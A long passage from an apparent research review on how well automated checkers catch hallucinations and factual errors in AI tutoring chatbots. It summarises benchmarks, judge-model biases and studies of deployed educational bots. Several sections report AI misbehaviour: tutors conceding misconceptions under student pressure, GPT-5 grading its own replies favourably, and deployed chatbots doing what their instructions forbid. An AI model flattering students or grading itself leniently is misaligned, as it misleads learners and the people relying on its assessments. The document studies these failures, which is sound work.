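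The errors came from two sources. Five chatbots wrote 91,785 ordinary replies, and GPT-4 labelled 24% of them as hallucinations. GPT-4 also wrote 36,714 false replies on request. The researchers trained their own judge model, HalluJudge, on 60% of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Judge | Macro F1, all replies | Errors written to order | Natural replies | Natural hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
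| HalluJudge | 84.9 | 98.1 | 58.6 | about 18% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 80.2 | 80.5 | 72.2 | about 46% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 76.4 | 74.9 | 69.3 | about 37% |

(The last column follows from the published accuracy and average recall, if hallucinations are as common in the test portion as in the whole set.)

HalluJudge has the best overall score only because it detects GPT-4's deliberate errors almost perfectly. On natural replies its accuracy was 79.4%, just three points better than never flagging anything. Luo and colleagues suggest that HalluJudge, with 7 billion parameters, was too small for the harder task. It may also have learned how GPT-4 phrases errors it is asked to write, which would not help it detect errors that a chatbot makes unintentionally.

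The bottom row raises a doubt about the labels. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 made them with the help of a known good reply and three worked examples. Without that help, it found only about 37% of the hallucinations it had labelled. This could mean that the good reply is very useful for spotting errors, or that some labels mark harmless differences from it. People reviewed 850 replies that the judges had flagged, with GPT-4o as a third annotator, but reviewing flagged replies can't show how many hallucinations the judges missed.

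Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *DiaHalu* by having researchers in linguistics and language technology label the conversations. The 1,103 conversations came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 talking to another copy of itself, with some editing to make the user's side sound human. The annotators found hallucinations in 43% of the conversations and agreed closely with one another.

GPT-4's flags were right 75.2% of the time, but it found 37.6% of the conversations with hallucinations. Its F1 of 50.1 was the best of the ten methods in the main comparison, and random guessing scored 43.7. A method that sampled several answers and compared them by textual entailment scored 40.1, and GPT-3.5 found 3.4% of the conversations with hallucinations.

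GPT-4 did much better on mathematics problems, with an F1 of 67.2, or 74.1 when prompted to reason step by step. Retrieving documents raised its F1 on general knowledge questions from 45.8 to 55.4. Its F1 for casual conversation was only 32.3. All these models are now obsolete, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to the performance of what a school could buy today.

### Whether contradictions are easier to find than false facts

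Scores from different papers can't show whether contradictions really are easier to detect, because the papers use different material and measures. But Chen and colleagues also asked models to name the type of each error, using the same conversations and annotators.

| Type of error | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence (conflicts within the conversation) | 25.0 | 30.5 |
| False facts | 29.4 | 19.0 |
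| Errors in mathematical reasoning | 55.7 | 45.4 |
| Irrelevance | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Overreliance (trusting a faulty context) | 4.7 | 4.8 |

The scores are F1 scores. GPT-4 was slightly better at detecting false facts, but Gemini was clearly better at detecting incoherence. The scores for mathematical errors are high partly because nearly every error in the mathematics conversations was of that type, so a model could guess the error type from the subject.

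The last row, overreliance, should worry designers of tutors most. In one example, a speaker says that his father is a policeman and so works in a barber shop, and the chatbot replies that being a policeman in a barber shop takes skill. A tutor makes the same kind of mistake when it tells a student that 64 is correct. There were only a few dozen examples, so the exact scores are unreliable, but neither model had any success identifying this type.

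### Multi-turn records in late 2026

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 much newer models. Part of their benchmark uses records of agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases. They had models insert one error into a genuine record and adjust the later steps to match. In one case, a database gives an author's ID number as 5 and the agent reports it as 8. A tutor makes a very similar error when it reads "64" and replies "You answered 48".

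Half of the records contained an error, so guessing would score 50%. On English records, the best models were GPT-5.4 at 72.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72.3%. On Chinese records, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6% and the other 13 models scored between 45% and 55%. GPT-5.4 scored 22 points lower on Chinese records than on English ones.

The test itself probably accounts for some of this weakness. People who checked a sample of 100 records in each language judged 92% of the inserted changes valid in English but only 84% in Chinese. The unedited records count as free of errors, so if an agent had made a mistake in one of them, a model that flagged it would be marked wrong. The records are also full of tool definitions and intermediate steps, which makes them harder to follow than most lessons. When Lewis and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full history of ordinary conversations, it found most contradictions,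 although their figure leaves out false alarms.

Qiu and colleagues also ran the 14 models on existing collections of natural errors to test whether artificial errors are a fair substitute. On English factual text, the models' accuracy on artificial errors correlated at 0.95 with their accuracy on natural ones. On agent records, the correlation was only 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models.

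They conclude that the benchmark can serve as a proxy for natural errors. For factual text this seems right, at least for ranking models. For multi-turn records, they report a correlation of 0.87 in recall, but recall alone is weak support. A model that flags nearly everything will have high recall on any test, so the correlation could just mean that some models flag more than others. A school choosing a model for local checks should therefore put little weight on its accuracy on the artificial records.

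### Checking facts from memory

The other part of the benchmark is closer to global verification. Qiu and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and from question-answering collections, used language models to change names, numbers or details, and asked the 14 models whether each text contained an error. In the main test, the models had to rely on memory. They could answer "uncertain", which earned half a mark.

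Half a mark for uncertainty makes it possible to work out how often each model was right when it did give a verdict. On the English passages:

| Model | Published score | Answered "uncertain" | Right when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 16% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 56% | 84% |

GPT-5 Mini ranks poorly in the published results, but its verdicts were more reliable than GPT-5.4's because it gave fewer of them. A checker like this might be the better choice for a tutor that can look up the doubtful cases. Newer models were already on sale when the paper appeared, so the best current models could probably score higher.

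Locating an error was harder than detecting that a reply contained one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1 for locating the changed words, 73.0, and corrected 86% of the errors it located. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 42.9 and corrected 64% of the errors it located. A tutoring system needs both abilities if it is to repair a faulty reply rather than just withhold it.

The researchers also wrote encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 93% of the English ones "uncertain" and only 7% false, whereas GPT-5 Mini labeled 93% false. Because this part of the test contained only fabricated articles, a model that labels anything unfamiliar false would score well. "Uncertain" seems the more sensible answer for a tutor, since a student may ask about a local historical figure the model has no information about.

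Researchers can also misjudge how hard their artificial errors are to detect. The models' average recall was 88% for changes designed to be obvious, 77% for moderate ones and 82% for subtle ones. The subtle passages may have been easier to detect because they often included an invented detail as well as small changes to dates or names.

Web search improved the performance of the five Qwen3 models the researchers tried it on, generally more than letting the models reason first did. But search results were sometimes incomplete or irrelevant, and weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it.

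### Checking claims against documents

The strongest recent results come from checkers that receive the relevant documents. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to find statements that contradict a source or lack support in it. During training, a larger model identified errors in the small model's reasoning and generated a guiding question without revealing the answer. The training and test data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written responses in which people marked the hallucinated words.

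| Test | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, all responses | F1 | 84.8 |
| RAGTruth, descriptions of structured data | F1 | 92.0 |
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | F1 | 72.7 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | F1 | 71.9 |
| LLM-AggreFact, without its RAGTruth part | Balanced accuracy | 75.9 |
| HaluEval | Accuracy | 69.8 |

The checker's overall F1 of 84.8 is raised a lot by its results on descriptions of structured data, such as a business's listed details, which tutors seldom write. Question answering is much closer to tutoring, and on that task the checker caught 67.5% of the bad answers.

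The last two rows give the checker's results on text unlike its training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good responses that pass and the share of bad ones the checker flags, so guessing scores 50%. Because the measures differ, it is impossible to tell how many points the checker lost on new material, but 70% to 76% is well below the accuracy a tutoring chatbot would need to correct itself automatically.

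Specialised training has also had mixed results elsewhere. HalluJudge reached a macro F1 of 82.6 on new dialogues but only 68.8 on question answering and 51.8 on summaries. Two models that Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned on their artificial errors improved on the team's own test and on an outside collection of Chinese text, but got worse on outside collections of English text and agent records. Presumably the models had learned what the inserted errors looked like as well as how to check a claim. A school with its own course material should test a checker on a sample of that material before trusting a published score.

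Dong and colleagues also compared their small model with general ones at marking the hallucinated words. It scored 63.3, against 51.8 for OpenAI's o3 and 42.9 for GPT-5. GPT-5 found 71% of the text the annotators had marked, against 60% for the small model, but only 31% of what GPT-5 marked matched the annotators' choices. Unlike GPT-5, the small model had learned from thousands of examples how these annotators decided where an error begins and ends, so its higher score does not necessarily mean it is better at finding errors.

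The checker scored much higher, 89.0, on a test of mathematical reasoning that involved locating wrong steps in worked solutions. The researchers started with 1,000 automatically labeled solutions, had Claude 4.6 Sonnet judge every step, and kept only the 614 solutions where it agreed with all the labels. This filtering removes many bad labels, but it also removes the solutions that are hard to judge, so the score is probably higher than the checker would get on ordinary student work.

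### How far to trust a judge model

Judge models now do much of the grading in this field, and some of their faults are unrelated to knowledge. Luo and colleagues showed models two replies, only one of which contained a hallucination, and asked which was bad, then swapped the order and asked again.

| Judge | Right when the bad reply came first | Right when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98% | 5% |
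| Vicuna-33B | 8% | 98% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 91% | 86% |

The smaller Vicuna model almost always chose the first reply, and the larger one almost always chose the second. A researcher who tested only one order could mistake either model for an excellent judge. GPT-4 showed much less of this bias. The bias is easy to detect by asking twice, with the order of the replies swapped the second time.

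Judges can also agree on how models rank but disagree on their scores. In the benchmark of 14 models, a judge had to decide whether the words a model pointed to matched the real error. The average F1 was 44 with fixed matching rules instead of a judge, about 37 with Qwen3.5 as the judge, and 32 with GLM-4.7. The models finished in nearly the same order each time. A judge's score is therefore reasonable evidence that one checker is better than another, but weaker evidence that a checker is good enough to use.

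### Tests on educational text

*On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments* (Jia, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested checkers on feedback about project reports from a graduate programming course. Two people labelled 1,430 sentences of machine-written feedback, and about 29% contained a hallucination. The labels record whether each sentence is faithful to the student's report, so a sentence recommending a table of contents is a hallucination if the report already has one.

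The researchers tried an entailment model, with the report as the premise and a feedback sentence as the hypothesis, and a prompted GPT-3.5.

| Checker | Macro F1 | F1 for hallucinated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 58.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.9 | 48.8 |
| Entailment model, fine-tuned | 69.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 72.1 | 57.2 |

Fine-tuning on the human labels improved both checkers by about 12 points, but Jia and colleagues still considered them too unreliable for practical use. All the feedback concerned the same 50 reports, so it isn't clear that the gain would carry over to another course. The two fine-tuned checkers also score too close together to tell which is better, because each macro F1 is uncertain by more than three points either way.

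The labels count some true statements as hallucinations. The feedback systems could read the text of a report but not its images, so when one generated a complaint about small type in the code, the annotators labeled it a hallucination even though the type was small. A checker trained on these labels would learn to flag such statements too. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop a tutor from guessing, but the scores shouldn't be read as measures of factual accuracy.

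The main test for conversations between tutors and students is MRBench, which Maurya and co-authors published in 2025. It contains 192 mathematics conversations in which a student has made a mistake, with 1,596 possible next replies from human tutors and language models. People graded each reply on eight dimensions. In the BEA 2025 shared task, a contest at a workshop on language technology for education, teams then built systems to predict such grades on four of those dimensions.

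| Dimension | In the contest? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | No | Consistency with what the student has said |
| Revealing the answer | No | Whether the tutor gives an answer away, and whether that answer is right |
| Mistake identification | Yes | Whether the tutor notices that there is a mistake |
| Mistake location | Yes | Whether the tutor points to a genuine mistake and where it is |
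| Guidance | Yes | Whether the help is correct and relevant |
| Actionability | Yes | Whether the student can tell what to do next |
| Tone | No | Manner only |
| Human-likeness | No | Manner only |

The contest left out coherence, the dimension closest to a local contradiction check. None of the four dimensions it kept tests only factual accuracy. Mistake location and guidance both require the tutor to be right about the mathematics, but a reply could also get a low grade for being vague. If a tutor told the student who answered 64, "There's a mistake in your answer of 48", the reply would deserve full marks for noticing a mistake, even though it misreports the student's answer.

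More than 50 teams entered. The best macro F1 scores ranged from 0.58 for guidance to 0.72 for mistake identification. These scores are not comparable with scores for two-way checks because the systems had to choose among three grades, "yes", "to some extent" and "no", and the middle grade is hard to predict. The results show that automatic grading of tutoring was still unreliable in 2025. The test did not measure how well a system would catch contradictions or false statements. Every student in the test had made a mistake, so it also can't show whether a checker would notice a tutor correcting a student who was right.

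### Why most flags can be false

The 2020 classifier was 84.7% accurate on a balanced test, but three quarters of its flags were false in unfiltered conversations. This happens to any imperfect checker when errors are rare.

Suppose a tutor gives 2,000 replies and 5% of them are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong replies and mistakenly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 80 of the 100 wrong replies and 95 of the 1,900 good ones, so only 80 of its 175 flags, or 46%, are right. If half the replies were wrong, as in many test sets, 94% of its flags would be right.

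In general, if a share b of replies are wrong, and the checker has recall r and flags a share f of good replies, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The table shows the precision for a recall of 80%.

| Share of replies that are wrong | Flags 1% of good replies | Flags 5% | Flags 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| 25% | 96% | 84% | 73% |
| 10% | 90% | 64% | 47% |
| 5% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
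| 1% | 45% | 14% | 7% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the formula also applies to published results. In the natural replies that Luo and colleagues collected, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 caught about 46% of the hallucinations and flagged about 6% of the good replies. Since 24% of the replies were labelled as hallucinations, about 69% of its flags were correct. If only 5% of the replies had been hallucinations, that share would have fallen to about 28%.

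Catching more errors barely improves precision. In the example with 2,000 replies, only 51% of flags would be correct even if the checker had perfect recall. Reducing the share of good replies that are flagged from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 81%. Developers of tutoring checkers should therefore report how many good replies their checkers flag, because F1 on a balanced test set does not show this.

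A checker with 46% precision can still be useful. In the example, only 20 of the 1,825 replies it passes are wrong, or 1.1%, compared with 5% before checking. It also wrongly flags 95 good replies. These false flags do little harm if a flag only triggers a second check, but much more if it makes the tutor retract a correct explanation in front of a student.

As tutors improve, a smaller share of the checker's flags are right. If a school switches to a tutor that is wrong 1% of the time and keeps the same checker, that share will drop from 46% to 14%, and staff who review the flags may reasonably conclude that the checker has stopped working.

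## Controlled studies that grade tutor responses for errors

Researchers measure how often tutors make errors by giving several tutors the same conversations, collecting each tutor's next reply, and having people or a judge model grade it. Most of these studies put every factual error in a single category, but Petukhova and colleagues separate replies that misstate the conversation from replies that get the mathematics wrong. Their results therefore give a rough idea of how many errors each check could catch.

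### Misreports and wrong mathematics

Petukhova and colleagues sampled 1,000 points in mathematics conversations where a tutor had to reply. Their published rates imply that the student was wrong at 479 of these points and right at 521. Unlike MRBench, the test can therefore show how tutors respond to students who are right.

GPT-5 graded every reply and assigned each non-factual one to the error category that fit best. It rated 96.2% of its own replies factual, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model. The table shows the number of faulty replies out of 1,000, calculated from the published percentages.

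| Tutor | Misstates the problem | Misreports the student | Wrong feedback or solution | Other | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 9 | 25 | 3 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 5 | 480 | 129 | 5 | 619 |
| SocraticLM | 299 | 15 | 181 | 3 | 498 |
| TutorRL-7B | 229 | 96 | 270 | 7 | 602 |
| Qwen3-8B | 323 | 100 | 435 | 5 | 863 |

SocraticLM and TutorRL-7B are models trained specifically to tutor, SocraticLM on artificial dialogues in which the tutor teaches by asking questions, and TutorRL-7B by trial and error with simulated students. Qwen3-8B is a small open model with no training in tutoring. The "Other" category covers errors such as inventing a name for the student.

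Misstating the problem and misreporting the student's work are local errors, and wrong feedback is a global error. One reply by TutorRL-7B contains both kinds. In the problem, Max has 8 children. Two of them have 5 children each, and the other six have 8 each, as Max does, so he has 6 × 8 + 2 × 5 = 58 grandchildren. The student gave the six 7 children each and got 52. TutorRL-7B wrote that 6 × 7 was correctly calculated, which confirms the student's mistake, and that the other two have 3 children each, which contradicts the problem. The judge had to choose one category per reply, so the table counts a reply like this only once.

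A perfect local check would have caught 10 of GPT-5's 38 faulty replies, and a perfect global check would have caught 25. For GPT-4.1-nano, a perfect local check would have caught 485 of 619. A school using a strong model should therefore probably focus on checking the mathematics, while a school using a very small one should first make sure that its replies are consistent with the conversation. But GPT-5 made so few errors that the split could easily be different in another sample. Weak models also don't always make mainly local errors, as only about half of Qwen3-8B's were local.

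SocraticLM's score of about 50% overstates how well it tutors. Petukhova and colleagues found that it often avoided errors by asking generic questions that ignored the student's misconception. Its questions could also misstate the problem. In one example, the problem is to find how many carrot sticks a boy has to eat to earn five cookies, but SocraticLM asks how many "carrot strips" he can have.

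Of the two general models, GPT-4.1-nano did worse when the student was wrong, giving faulty replies 84% of the time, compared with 41% when the student was right. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, with 12 faulty replies to students who were wrong and 26 to students who were right. One possible reason is that the model sometimes looked for a mistake that wasn't there, but the published categories don't show how many of the 26 were false corrections.

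### The effect of a reference solution

Petukhova and colleagues also fine-tuned small models on tutoring conversations and varied the information the models were given for each reply. Some versions were given only the conversation. Others were also given a reference solution, a flag stating whether the student's solution was correct, or both. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, with errors counted per 1,000 replies.

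| Information given to the tutor | Factual replies | Factual when the student was wrong | Misstates the problem | Misreports the student | Wrong feedback or solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 46.3% | 21.5% | 218 | 96 | 203 |
| Plus correctness flag | 55.6% | 35.9% | 143 | 116 | 163 |
| Plus reference solution | 49.7% | 26.5% | 204 | 103 | 176 |
| Plus both | 59.7% | 39.7% | 128 | 113 | 139 |

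Supplying both raised the share of factual replies by about 13 percentage points. The tutor made fewer mathematical errors and misstated the problem less often, but it misreported what students had written slightly more often. This makes sense because a reference solution contains no information about what the student wrote, so a tutor that has one still needs its replies checked against the conversation.

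More surprisingly, the one-word flag helped more than the worked solution. The flag alone added 9 points and the solution alone 3. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the gains were 13 and 5.5 points. In principle, the solution contains more information, since anyone who has it can work out the flag by comparing answers. Small models seem to be bad at this comparison.

An earlier experiment by Daheim and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave models about 1,000 student solutions, half of them wrong, and asked whether each one was right. Adding a reference solution raised GPT-3.5's average F1 from 0.59 to 0.97. Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, improved only from 0.78 to 0.80.

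Finding the first wrong step was harder for all the models. Even with the reference solution, the best score was 0.70, from Llama 3 70B. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would do better, but the difference between the two tasks still matters for design. A tutor with a reference solution can easily tell that 64 is wrong, but to find where the student went wrong, it still has to follow the student's working, which may take a different route from the solution.

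The flag in these experiments was always right because it came with the data. In a live tutor, a program would have to solve the problem and compare the answers, and its mistakes would reach the student. Petukhova and colleagues therefore describe the results as upper bounds. They prefer a design with separate components for solving the problem, checking the student's work and writing the reply.

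The pattern became less regular after a second stage of training, which taught the model to give the good reply in a pair a higher probability than the deliberately spoiled one. The version of Qwen3-8B that received only the flag dropped to 39.2%, mostly because of errors that the judge classed as "other". The version that received both the flag and the solution stayed at about 60%.

### Training on altered numbers

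Petukhova and colleagues read the faulty replies of their best Qwen model and found that it often miscopied numbers from the problem or the student's solution. To correct this, they automatically created 20,000 more training pairs, in which the bad reply was a good reply with its numbers changed. For example, if a good reply mentions the 12 gallons the driver used, the bad one might mention 15.

After training on the larger set, the model gave factual replies 70.1% of the time, up from 60.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer local errors.

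| Errors per 1,000 replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misstates the problem | 124 | 69 |
| Misreports the student | 93 | 64 |
| Wrong feedback or solution | 162 | 144 |
| Other | 20 | 22 |

Local errors fell by 84 and mathematical errors by 18. This is consistent with the extra pairs teaching the model to copy carefully without improving its algebra much. It is also encouraging, because a program can alter numbers very easily, whereas better mathematics usually requires a better model. Even so, only 57% of the improved model's replies to students who were wrong were factual.

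Training on pairs can also lower a model's score. GPT-4.1-nano improved from 38.1% to 84.4% when it was fine-tuned on good replies with both the flag and the solution available, then fell to 66.7% after training on the original pairs. Most of the loss was on students who were right, where its score fell from 92.5% to 63.2%. In one example, a student correctly worked out that 23 slices of cheesecake at $4 each raise $92, and the model asked whether "23 slices" meant 23 × $4 or 4 × 23. All the original pairs began with a student's mistake, so the model may have learned to question every answer.

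### How far to trust GPT-5's grades

One weakness of the 96.2% figure, which Petukhova and colleagues acknowledge, is that GPT-5 graded its own replies. In two of the four datasets, which supplied half of the sample, GPT-5 had also written the reference tutor replies given to the judge. A judge presumably rates a reply as safer when it resembles the reference, and GPT-5's replies are likely to resemble references that it wrote.

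Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 favoured itself when grading the quality of teaching. It rated 76% of its own factual replies as giving the student a clear next step. LoMTL, a small model trained to grade tutors, gave the same rating to 20% of them. Petukhova and colleagues think LoMTL was more accurate, because GPT-5's replies often gave away the whole solution and left the student with nothing to do.

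Ten people also made a total of 105 comparisons between pairs of replies. They preferred the final Qwen3-8B tutor to GPT-5 in 54.3% of cases, while GPT-5, acting as judge, mostly ranked its own replies higher. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with people's rankings was 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.52 for LoMTL. These comparisons concern overall quality, so they don't measure how often people would agree with GPT-5 that a particular reply was factually wrong.

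The definition of factuality is also a problem. The judge's instructions define it by their rule against invented numbers, calculations and details, which mostly tests for local errors. A judge who applied this definition literally would pass "64 is correct", because nothing in it is invented, and fail a tutor who correctly wrote 3/8x = 12 when the student had not. The instructions cover wrong mathematics only in the list of error categories, although the reference solution and the flag should help the judge notice it.

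A strict judge with these instructions could easily overcount local errors, and GPT-5 may have done so. It rated only 2% of the untuned Qwen3-8B's replies as factual when the student was wrong, which seems far too low for a model that can solve most school word problems. So the reported split between local and global errors is less certain than it looks, especially for the weaker models.

GPT-5's real rate is probably somewhat below 96%, but grading bias and an odd definition are unlikely to explain the 58-point gap between it and GPT-4.1-nano. The before-and-after comparisons for the Qwen models are even more reliable, because there is no obvious reason for GPT-5's grading to be biased towards one version over another.

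The conversations were also mostly artificial. In two of the datasets, a language model's solution to a mathematics problem stood in for the student, and the other two used a simulated student. Real students skip steps, misspell words and change their minds halfway through, so a tutor has more chances to misread them.

### Earlier studies with human graders

In the first studies, people graded responses from models that are now far out of date. For *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring*, two fluent Italian speakers chatted with a small generative tutor by rephrasing the student's side of 20 stored lessons. In 45% of the conversations, the tutor made what the researchers called an understanding error, such as misjudging the student's answer or giving a wrong translation.

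Generative tutors' replies had been as correct as human-written ones on the stored lessons, but one tutor of the same type failed in 9 of 20 conversations (45%) when people used their own words. This is a good reason to be cautious about every test that uses fixed transcripts, including the newer ones. The 45% isn't comparable with the per-reply rates above, because one bad reply is enough to make a whole conversation count as a failure.

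Daheim and colleagues tested their method, which assesses the student's solution before writing the reply, by having four teachers grade replies to 40 conversations. The teachers did not know which system had written each reply. GPT-3.5 wrote all the replies below except the last.

| What the tutor received before replying | Replies the teachers judged correct |
|---|---|
| No verdict on the student's solution | 37.5% |
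| A broad label, such as "careless" or "guess" | 22.5% |
| A written description of the student's error | 62.5% |
| A step-by-step comparison with a reference solution | 60.0% |
| (Human teacher's reply) | 45.0% |

The comparison in the fourth row comes from an algorithm that aligns two sequences. It matches the student's steps, in order, with the most similar steps in the reference solution and reports which are missing, extra or matched. The comparison could show, for example, that the student had left out a multiplication.

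A detailed description of the error helped a lot, but a broad label didn't help. With Llama 3 70B, teachers judged 71% of replies correct when the description was right and 33% when it was wrong. With GPT-3.5, the figure was 62.5% in both cases, which is hard to explain if the description helps by telling the tutor what went wrong. With only 40 conversations, the lack of a difference may be due to chance.

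The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where teachers judged fewer than half of the human teachers' replies to be correct. They had to decide whether each reply was factually correct with respect to the reference solution. A reply such as "How did you get that?" makes no claim to check against the solution, so some graders may have marked such replies down. The graders also agreed only weakly, at 0.25 on the same scale from chance to perfect agreement. The absolute percentages therefore mean little, but the improvement from 15 correct replies to 25 is probably real.

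Daheim and colleagues also used Llama 3 70B as a judge, applying the same questions to a larger set of conversations. It judged 37% of GPT-3.5's replies correct without the description and 66% with it, close to the teachers' grades. For Flan-T5, a small fine-tuned tutor, it judged 89% of replies correct, compared with 20% for the teachers. GPT-5 is a much better judge than Llama 3, but this disagreement shows why people need to check individual verdicts in the recent automatic results.

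### When students press a misconception

All of these studies grade a reply to a student who has only given an answer, but students also argue. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* introduces EduFrameTrap, a test in which the student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student then presses the tutor to agree. The test scores only the tutor's second reply.

The test covers 360 misconceptions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science. One language model proposed the misconceptions and another filtered them. Each appears in nine versions, one for each combination of three levels of confidence and three kinds of pressure. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since succeeded by newer models, on 2,268 of the resulting conversations.

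| Kind of pressure | What the student does | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced context | Cites a specialised setting where the claim might hold | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | Says that class notes support the claim | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | Begs the tutor not to say it's wrong again | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Both tutors gave in about 14% of the time overall, but under different kinds of pressure. The student's confidence made little difference to how often GPT-5.2 gave in. Claude gave in to advanced context most often when the student sounded unsure, including in 22 of 42 such conversations about chemistry.

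A tutor that gives in to a student's mistake can pass a check against the conversation, because its reply agrees with the student's latest message. In one conversation, the student says the solution of x² = 9 is x = 3, and GPT-5.2 replies that they are looking for all numbers whose square is 9. The student then mentions complex analysis, where mathematicians may choose a single root, and GPT-5.2 concedes that x = 3 is the correct solution in such settings.

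A better checker would also compare the reply with the tutor's earlier turns. To detect a conflict, it would still have to work out that −3 is another number whose square is 9, and the words "in those specific frames" make the contradiction even less clear. Comparing the reply with a reference solution, x = 3 or x = −3, is much more reliable because the reference doesn't change when the student objects.

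Some concessions would also pass a global check. A student who believes that cells need oxygen only for breathing, and not for getting energy from food, asks the tutor to confirm that this is basically right. GPT-5.2 apologises and replies that, in a general sense, the student is right that we need oxygen to breathe. That statement is true, but the student will probably think it confirms the misconception.

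In an economics example, minimum wages have no effect on employment according to the student's notes, so GPT-5.2 replies that this is the correct answer for the student's course. Only the course documents could show whether it is. Economists also disagree about how much minimum wages affect employment, so this example is a less clear test than x² = 9 of whether the model gives in to the student.

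For these cases, tracking the tutor's verdict may work better than tracking its individual claims. A program could record that the tutor judged the student's answer wrong, and flag any later reply that drops this verdict when the student has offered no new working. This check needs only the transcript. It would also flag a tutor that rightly corrects an earlier verdict, so the program should check the reference solution before blocking the reply.

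The 14% is probably an underestimate. Two judge models graded each reply, and the researchers settled every disagreement themselves. They also reread 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 in which the tutor had given in. If the same share of all replies passed by both judges were wrong, the overall rate would be about 23%, though 98 is a small sample.

GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, flagged none of its own 2,263 replies. After the researchers settled the disagreements, 14.2% of those replies counted as giving in. GPT-5.2 was also lenient with Claude, flagging 5.3% of its replies, so the cause may be a high threshold as much as favouritism. Either way, the result makes the grades GPT-5 gave itself in the study by Petukhova and colleagues look less reliable.

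EduFrameTrap has no condition in which the student asks again without applying pressure. Some of the 14% might therefore be errors that the tutor would have made anyway. The student's lines also come from templates, so the student never responds to what the tutor said.

### Factual errors over several turns

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) compared single replies with conversations of five to eight turns in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It focused mainly on harm to learning, such as giving away answers, but one of its 11 categories covers false and misleading content, including made-up facts, misleading scientific explanations and one-sided claims.

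For ten open models, the average rate of such content was 60.5% in single replies and 11.9% in longer conversations. GPT-5-mini's rates were much lower, ranging across the three subjects from 4% to 12% in single replies and from 0% to 6% in conversations. Most of the other categories got worse in longer conversations, and the rate for the one covering unhealthy dependence on the tutor rose from 17.7% to 77.8%.

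The grading was more careful than in the studies that relied on one judge. Three models from different developers voted on each reply, and two doctoral students with teaching experience checked a sample of 900 single replies and 300 conversations. Agreement was substantial, at 0.76.

Hazra and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps models stay factual, but the drop could be due as much to the questions as to the length, because the conversations and single replies used different ones. For the single replies, a language model added a follow-up to each problem that was meant to elicit a particular kind of bad teaching. For the conversations, it wrote a series of increasingly demanding student messages. In one example, the student begins by asking how the prices of white and brown socks are related and ends by begging the tutor to solve the problem. Solving it may be bad teaching, but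 the request does little to prompt a false statement.

A fairer test would ask a tutor the same question at the start of a lesson and again after twenty minutes. It should also count local errors, such as misreporting what the student said. A tutor has more to misreport as a lesson goes on, yet this error is not among the 48 specific risks that Hazra and colleagues list.

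## Errors observed in deployed educational chatbots

Unlike controlled tests, records of real use can show how often errors occur when students ask their own questions of a chatbot set up for their course. For *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots that teachers in higher education had built on Playlab, a non-profit platform. Teachers on Playlab write a chatbot's instructions in ordinary language and can attach files such as a syllabus.

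The analysis covers the 900 conversations that intended users, mostly students, held with 35 of these chatbots between February 2025 and July 2026. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked each conversation for 29 kinds of failure. The table shows the six most common kinds and two others that concern contradiction and course material.

| Failure | What counts | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped workflow step | Omitting a step the teacher's instructions require | 53.8% |
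| No introduction | Not telling the student what the chatbot can do | 33.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Too much content at once for the student or the task | 27.1% |
| Several questions at once | The student answers one at most, and the rest are lost | 21.1% |
| Forbidden action | Doing something the instructions explicitly rule out | 16.6% |
| Incorrect content | False, fabricated or miscalculated information, or a misgraded answer | 10.1% |
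| Internal inconsistency | Contradicting something the chatbot said earlier | At most 10% |
| Grounding failure | Ignoring or misreading material the teacher supplied | At most 10% |

Skipped steps were more than five times as common as incorrect content. Neither a local nor a global check would catch most of them, because a chatbot that leaves out the closing summary its teacher asked for has not said anything false. The 53.8% figure for skipped steps may be somewhat inflated, because the student left after a single exchange in 28% of the conversations, and the definition doesn't say whether a summary the conversation never reached counts as skipped.

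Only six kinds of failure appeared in more than 10% of conversations. The rarest of these was incorrect content, found in 91 conversations. Internal inconsistency and grounding failure were not among the six, so each affected at most 90 conversations. A chatbot can contradict itself only if it replies at least twice, which happened in about 650 conversations, so up to 14% of those could have contained a self-contradiction.

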